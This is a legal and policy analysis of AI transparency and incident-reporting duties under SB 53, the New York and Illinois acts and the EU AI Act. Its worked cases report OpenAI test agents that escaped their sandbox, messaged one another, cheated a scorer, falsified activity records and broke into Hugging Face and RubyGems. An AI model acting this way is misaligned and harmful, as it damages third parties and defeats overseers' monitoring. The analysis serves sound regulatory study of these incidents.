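In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish assessments it had committed to. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year, involving the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full release of GPT-5.6 in July, and the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

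The Midas Project complains that none of the three system cards gave a risk tier for, or had a section on, any of the Frontier Governance Framework's four categories (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control). OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. That danger had drawn attention in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment.

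OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. Its answer doesn't explain why the system cards left out the new framework's categories.

No official finding on the allegation has become public. Two weeks after the allegation appeared, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but adds that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.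 When the state sued OpenAI in November, the caption of its complaint cited laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

The missing tiers are the weaker part of the Midas Project's case. In its framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no tiers for manipulation and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI says it will document its assessment results and publish details, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. For cyberattacks, readers also lose little from the omission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That description closely resembles the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework.

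The case on loss of control is stronger. OpenAI's framework says the company currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment and its result, and if it didn't, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best reply would be that the alignment evaluations in Astra's system card, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, are its assessment of loss of control. The Attorney General would then have to compare those tests with the abilities the framework describes, such as evading monitoring or acquiring resources despite active countermeasures.

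The allegation about the June preview also depends on why OpenAI shared the model. If OpenAI did so mainly for evaluation, it had not yet deployed the model, and the law did not require a report.

### Earlier complaints

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards under the Preparedness Framework against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

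OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

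Because OpenAI had published a report in that case, its critics could compare the "high" rating and OpenAI's reading of the rule with the text of the framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In July the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI might have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. This is the easiest complaint to check, because anyone can look for a report on the company's website. But the law requires the report only if Grok 4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders often have to estimate how many operations a model took.

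### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models in development are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. Several of the duties apply to such models, but the duty to publish a transparency report does not.

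| Duty | Does it apply to a model used only in-house? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, including internal use and the security of unreleased weights | The public |
| Transparency report | No, not until the developer deploys the model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Yes, if a large developer has assessed them | Cal OES |
| Critical safety incident report | Yes, and the report must say whether the incident involved internal use | Cal OES |
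| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No report required |
| EU notice that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | It can fall due before release | European Commission |
| EU Model Report | Not before the provider puts the model on the EU market | AI Office |

A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. The company's framework would describe how it handles internal use in general, but readers would not learn that the model existed or how it had performed in tests. If a company holds a model back because it is too dangerous, the public learns less about it than about a safer model on sale.

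There is a reasonable case for confidentiality. Criminals can't misuse a model they have no access to, and a detailed account of what it can do might encourage people to steal its weights. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping the summaries secret, which was that they could contain information that threatens public safety. This argument is weaker for loss of control, because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone outside has used it. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, so the version inside the company may be more dangerous than the one it releases.

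Companies can disclose more than the law requires, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that the unreleased model might have critical hacking abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, two days before the release. SB 53 required no public report until the release, so the public had almost four weeks' warning that the law did not guarantee.

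OpenAI has also said that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. If that evaluation assessed catastrophic risk, OpenAI owed Cal OES a summary of it but did not have to publish the result. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. For now, the public learns about a model that a company never releases only if the company announces it, an employee or journalist reveals it, or something goes wrong.

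## Deciding whether an incident must be reported, and reporting it

A developer has to detect an incident, classify it under each law, work out when the reporting period began and notify the right authority. In the EU, it usually also has to follow up. Classification makes the biggest difference, because the three states mostly require a report only after a death or injury, whereas the EU also expects one when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody is harmed.

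The state acts require a large developer's framework to describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, but they don't prescribe which records to keep or where to look. A developer that monitors its models loosely will discover fewer incidents and so have to report fewer.

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. The text in *AI Act Documents* requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission wants providers to start keeping records before an incident, because evidence of what led to it is scattered and easily overwritten. For example, a company that deletes its access logs after 30 days may be unable to reconstruct a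 theft it discovers 90 days after it happened.

### Critical safety incidents in the three states

AGORA's copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes, and probably on a catastrophic scale |
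| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The New York and Illinois acts use the same definition. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* also lists loss of property as an outcome that makes a loss of control reportable, but the enacted texts mention only death and bodily injury. The loss-of-control category would therefore not cover a model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $200 million worth of data.

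A theft of weights becomes reportable under the theft category only once somebody is hurt, even if a hostile government steals the weights of an extremely dangerous model. The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken finger would be enough.

Developers may also not have to report some incidents that cause more than a single injury but less than a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist uses expert help from a model to release a toxin that kills 30 people. If nobody stole the weights, the developer never lost control of the model, and the model didn't deceive its developer, only the catastrophic-risk category could apply. On the most natural reading, 30 deaths fall short of its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Attorney General could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises as soon as it starts to cause harm, whatever the final toll, and the wording leaves some room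 for that.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. For example, a model might switch off logging for a task and then tell its developer's engineers that the logs are complete. The category covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving a customer would not count.

The definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Otherwise, developers would have to report the results of their own honesty tests. The exclusion doesn't obviously cover deception during a test of something else, such as the cybersecurity evaluation in which the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began. Even outside a test, the developer must decide whether the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and the acts don't explain how to measure the increase.

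### Serious incidents in the EU

EU law distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product that combines a model with other parts, such as a user interface. GPT-6 Astra is a model, and OpenAI's dots agents, which run on it, are a system. Many companies can build systems on the same model, and most of them did not train it.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

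- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition suits Article 73 of the Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Providers of those systems have 15 days to report an incident, ten if it may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 55 uses the same term, "serious incident", for the duty on providers of the most capable models, but the Act does not define it separately for them. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover that duty.

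The Commission had already addressed the problem in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Paragraph 103 covers any incident or malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four outcomes (European Commission, 2025). The word "indirectly" matters because a model usually causes harm through a system that somebody else built. If a hospital's software gives a patient a fatal dose because the underlying model misread a chart, the model's provider may have to report the death, even though it didn't make the software.

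Paragraph 103 also adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, even if no one is hurt. These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, in which an intruder, or the model itself, gets them out of secure storage. The Commission reasons that such a breach may affect the provider's duties to limit systemic risk and keep the model secure.

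Measure 9.3 of the Code also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident and sets a separate deadline for it. Its wording seems broader than the guidelines' because it covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, perhaps including an attack the model carried out on another company.

Adding breaches has a weaker legal basis than the rest of the definition. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are, by their own terms, not legally binding. A provider that did not report a theft could argue that Article 3 doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. The Commission could reply that Article 3 defines the term only for systems, so its meaning for models is open.

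The EU duty may also cover incidents that happen before a model is released. Recital 115 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and the Code's reporting commitment applies throughout the model's life. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

### Deadlines and when the clock starts

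| Regime and type of incident | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
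| All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that it poses this risk | 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | As above |
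| EU Code: death | As above | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | As above | 15 days | As above |

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A company could say that it discovered an incident only when its lawyers concluded that the event met the definition, perhaps weeks after its engineers found the evidence. The Illinois General Assembly instead chose to start the 72 hours when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a slow legal review doesn't delay the deadline.

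New York's deadline is less clear. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief. A court would probably apply whichever deadline came first. A developer might argue that meeting either one is enough, but it could then wait for its own formal determination, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect.

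The Code's deadlines also apply if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and they allow for exceptional circumstances. The AI Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay", so Meta, which has not signed the Code, has no fixed deadline. But the Commission suggests that providers that have not signed the Code compare their own measures with the Code's, which would make a much slower schedule hard to defend.

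### A theft discovered on 1 March 2027

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and use the model to hack robots in a furniture factory, and one of them breaks a worker's arm. The developer learns of the theft and the injury at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. It is a large frontier developer that has signed the Code and offers the model in all three states and the EU.

California and the Code set their deadlines in days and don't specify an hour. The usual way of counting would give the developer until the end of the last day, but filing by 09:00 that day is safe on either reading.

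| File by | Filing | If nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Urgent disclosure to the police or another suitable authority, if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | New York report | Not required |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Illinois report, to both the agency and the Attorney General | Not required |
| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | Initial EU report | Still required |
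| Tuesday 16 March, 09:00 | California report | Not required |
| Saturday 3 April, 09:00 | First EU update, if the incident is unresolved and the initial report went in on 6 March at 09:00 | Still required |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Final EU report | Still required |

The need for an urgent disclosure depends on whether the danger continues. If the thieves can still control the robots, the developer has until Tuesday morning to alert the police. If the factory has shut the robots down and nothing else suggests an imminent attack, the developer may not need to make an urgent disclosure. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the 24-hour rule. This leaves some doubt about whether an urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would make both.

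In the EU, the worker's injury might have its own 15-day deadline if it counts as serious harm to health. The developer wouldn't normally need to report it separately, because the report due on 6 March must already describe the harm and the victim.

Without an injury, the developer does not have to make any of the state filings, unless the theft also involved the model deceiving the developer in a way that met the deception category. This includes the urgent disclosure, because the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. For example, if the developer learned that the thieves planned to attack a hospital the next day but had not yet hurt anyone, the three acts would not require it to warn the police. Other laws might, and most companies would presumably call anyway.

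Companies also rarely learn everything at once. If the developer had confirmed the theft on 22 February and heard about the worker on 1 March, its initial EU report would have been due on 27 February, but the state deadlines would not change. European officials could know about the theft for several days before any of the three states had a right to a report.

### What a report must contain

California's reporting form must cover only four items:

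- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York's form covers the same four items. Illinois's reporting mechanism includes all four, but its list of what a developer's disclosure must contain omits internal use. None of the three acts requires the developer to explain the cause, identify the victims or describe its response. In the factory case, a few sentences could meet all three states' requirements.

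The EU asks for much more. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and its fields follow the Code. The initial report must give:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximations;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
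4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A provider that lacks some of this information at first must state in its report what is missing. Providers file through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform. act legal points out that the template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

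In the states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to. Cal OES might therefore never learn that the thieves had also taken a second model, unless that theft was itself reportable. Signatories of the Code must update their report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider is the first to judge whether it has done this, but the longer it waits to decide, the more updates it must write.

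### Speed, accuracy and the developer's judgement

An early report gives officials more time to act, but it is more likely to be wrong. In the factory case, the police might take weeks to establish that the attackers used the stolen model rather than another one. California's 15-day deadline leaves time for some of that work. But it fits less well with the legislature's stated aim of letting the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", since thieves could copy the weights many times in two weeks.

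The 72-hour deadline is less burdensome than it may look because the form is short. Deciding whether an event qualifies takes longer, but a company can report on a reasonable belief without waiting for proof. New York and Illinois require a fast first report but make corrections optional, so if the first account is wrong, the state may never receive a better one. The Code balances speed and accuracy better because companies submit an incomplete report quickly and the full explanation later, although staff must then keep writing updates while they deal with the incident.

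Fear of legal consequences can also delay a report. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. The reporting sections of the three state acts contain no similar assurance.

If the trigger for reporting is a death or injury, an outsider can check whether it happened, so a company would find it hard to use its own interpretation to avoid reporting, but the report comes only after the harm. A trigger based on risk can produce a warning before anyone is hurt, as the deception category should, but it depends on the judgement of the company that has most to lose from reporting. If two developers saw a model tamper with its monitoring in the same way, one might report a materially increased catastrophic risk while the other recorded a software fault, and officials would hear only from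 the first. Members of the public can also report incidents to the states, but they are unlikely to know what happened inside a company.

The theft of weights avoids much of this difficulty. It can be a warning of serious harm, and investigators can often establish it from access records without predicting what the thieves will do. The EU's approach is therefore better than the states' on this point, although people can still dispute whether a smaller breach is "serious".

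The EU's other triggers could cover far more events. A model with hundreds of millions of users may indirectly contribute to many infringements of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software, and its provider will not hear about most of them. The Code lets signatories combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period in one report, provided they meet the deadline for the first. It doesn't require a separate report for a near miss, so a provider could have many of them without having to file an incident report.

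## A worked case: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but it is uncertain whether EU law required it to.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task with software tools) had to break into a piece of software and retrieve data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to message one another and reach the internet.

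In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI research group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents could already work out the flags, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer appears not to have checked this, in which case the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

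OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that same week, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

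| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it then rebuilds the affected service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems |
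| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was almost certainly right about three of SB 53's four categories.

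**Theft of or access to weights.** The agents reached sensitive parts of OpenAI's research systems. But this category requires a death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody, so it would not apply even if the agents had taken a model's weights.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk include an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

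**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents, but this category also requires a death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer** is the only category that might have applied. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), found uncertainty in each of the category's conditions.

A model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide their activity. The METR report later supplied some evidence. Agents had done extensive research on falsifying their own activity records, and about 7% of the records investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were aimed at an automated scorer, not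 its staff, but its investigators rely on the same records to find out what its agents have done. Snow made his public statement 16 days before the METR report came out, and that report is the best public evidence of deception.

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better.

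The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in too remote from mass injury or enormous financial loss, and noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A state lawyer could use that account to make a respectable case that OpenAI had to report, though a developer could reject that case in good faith.

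Each category also concerns a frontier model, and outsiders don't know whether the research model took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI describes it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which could refer to parameters, training computation or both. If the research model fell below the threshold, the state would have to show that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had themselves deceived OpenAI, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model.

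California might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August and would have needed only a few basic facts. OpenAI published its own summary two weeks before that date.

### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force. They define a critical safety incident in the same way as California's, so they would probably have led to the same result. If the deception category applied, they would have required a report within 72 hours. Counted from 20 July, that deadline would have been 23 July, 12 days before California's. But OpenAI could have argued that the 72 hours began only when it learned that agents had falsified their records, since the break-in alone would not have given it a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred. Illinois would also have required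 a copy of the report to go to its Attorney General. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in any of the three states, because nothing suggested an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### The argument under EU law

Serious harm to property is the only one of the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident that plausibly fits the break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least where the definition applies to AI systems. The agents damaged no physical objects, so on that reading OpenAI had nothing to report. Even if property included data, access to five datasets might not be serious enough.

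The better argument for a duty to report relies on the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents covered. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could mean only attacks on a model, not attacks by one. LawAI answers that the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, so the model can be the attacker. The Code's broader wording supports that reading. The agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems, so part of the incident might count even on the narrow reading.

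Neither document is binding, so a company facing a fine could rely on the Act's own list of outcomes. LawAI answers that EU courts interpret a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording, and that incident reporting is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks they can't see for themselves. Relying on the list would also be awkward for OpenAI, which signed the Code and so accepted the broader wording.

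It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody has put on the EU market. OpenAI said in July that the main model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. LawAI therefore thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is the more natural basis for a report. OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the agents had started work but before they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have to be the main attacker, because an incident can count as serious if a model leads to it "indirectly". If its involvement triggered the duty to report, a useful report would have to cover the prototype too.

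Some legal scholars argue that the Act's duties already apply during development if the developer intends to offer the model in the EU, so the release date may matter less. But that argument does not cover a model the developer never plans to sell, so OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting if the research model had acted alone.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline, counted from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, ran out around 25 July, before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI was willing to report this incident, but a cautious company might do so without believing the law requires it.

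### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

OpenAI did not report to the AI Office an earlier attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May 2026 a member of the RubyGems security team said the registry had paused new sign-ups because of a "major malicious attack". In September three researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found their case convincing mainly because the packages used in the attack behaved like agents that OpenAI had already admitted were its own. Some of the packages tried to steal users' access keys, but it is not clear whether they succeeded. OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*), but the agents could still have caused a serious breach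 while carrying them out.

Willison thought OpenAI had failed to tell RubyGems either because it could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or because it knew and kept quiet. The difference matters legally because the Code's deadlines depend on what the provider knows or suspects. If OpenAI knew nothing in May, no deadline had started by then. The researchers' findings in September could have started one if the breach was serious.

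A narrow view of the law doesn't easily explain the omission, because OpenAI did report an incident that seems less harmful. Its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and made about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the agents stole nothing and that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't say when.

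The third case is a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. LawAI lists it among recent AI incidents and writes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. Few details are public. The portal's location would not necessarily exempt OpenAI from reporting the breach, since the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't require the harm to occur in Europe.

| Incident | State definition | EU duty | Did OpenAI tell the AI Office? |
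|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Apparently not met: no known injury or deception of OpenAI | Arguable, if the breach was serious | No |
| Australian health portal, June | Apparently not met, for the same reasons | Arguable, but with few known facts | It has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Arguable under the deception category only | Arguable as a cybersecurity breach | Yes |

### Proposals to widen the duty

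After California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, LawAI proposed amendments to SB 53. Five of them bear directly on these incidents:

- **Triggers without harm.** A developer would report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also need reasonable procedures for detecting such events.
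- **Near misses.** It would report these too, along with any other incident that it believes matters to public safety, public health or national security.
- **A duty attached to the developer.** A frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations or still in training.
- **Powers to investigate.** Cal OES could demand records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings.
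- **Preservation of evidence.** Developers would keep evidence of an incident for five years.

The reporting trigger for circumventing controls could have made the biggest difference. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May. Under LawAI's definition and SB 53's existing 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might still not have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so the company might have failed to report in June as well. The proposed duty to have detection procedures addresses this weakness, though its effect would depend on what regulators accept as reasonable.

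If the duty applied to the developer, it would not matter how much computation the research model took to train. But the duty would not cover a company that has never trained a frontier model, however dangerous its smaller models become.

The case for investigative powers rests on the limits of the METR inquiry. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May, and excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was very forthcoming within those limits, but a state agency with investigative powers could have asked what the company knew in May and how it responded. Some evidence may already have been gone by the time an agency asked, because OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the affected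 service in July. A duty to preserve evidence would help only if staff recognised the incident before they repaired the system.

### Over-reporting, cost and legal exposure

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the current law, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable, because models often break the rules of their tests. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If circumventing any control counted as a reportable incident, an agent that opened one forbidden file could trigger a report, and a test with 1,200 misbehaving agents could trigger 1,200 reports.

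The number of serious cases is probably smaller. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 public. An agency could read that many short reports. LawAI's circumvention trigger still needs a limit, such as covering only agents that reach the internet or another system without permission, and developers should combine related events in one report. The triggers for autonomous cyberattacks and stolen weights are narrower and need less work.

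Near misses are harder to define. LawAI's catch-all for California depends on what the developer believes is important, which avoids punishing honest mistakes but lets a complacent company report little. For the EU, LawAI would cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. This resembles the test in SB 53's deception category, which LawAI criticises because developers can't apply it with confidence. A list of observable events, such as an agent obtaining working passwords for another company's systems, would be easier to enforce but would leave out dangers nobody had thought to list.

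Reporting an incident need not cost much. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with a fuller account after the company has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one. Investigations are more expensive. METR's inquiry had a narrow scope, but it still took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. $400,000 is less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, so a shortage of skilled government investigators may limit investigations more than the companies' budgets do.

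Legal exposure is the most serious of the three objections. A company that describes how it lost control of its agents gives prosecutors and potential claimants useful evidence. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

For the EU, LawAI suggests a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which shields people from sanctions when they report incidents. A softer version would have the AI Office assume good faith from companies that report everything. LawAI's proposed amendments for California include no such protection, although they would let the state compel testimony and publish what it finds. Full immunity would go too far, because a reckless developer could escape punishment by reporting the incident. California could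 instead bar the use of the report itself as an admission, while letting prosecutors prove the same facts from other evidence.

Legal exposure also discourages voluntary disclosure, and a mandatory duty would help with this. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI published its account of the break-in, and California sued the company in November. A competitor that kept quiet about a similar incident might have faced no questions, but under LawAI's amendments its silence would be illegal.

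## Deciding what may be withheld

A safety report detailed enough for outsiders to judge a risk may also help someone cause harm. Suppose a developer tests whether its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards 30% of the time. An independent biologist would need to know the virus, the phrasing and the model's answers to judge how serious that is, but those details would also help someone trying to grow it. Competitors might also learn how the company tests and protects its models. All four regimes let developers keep some information from the public, and the developer makes the first decision about what to leave out.

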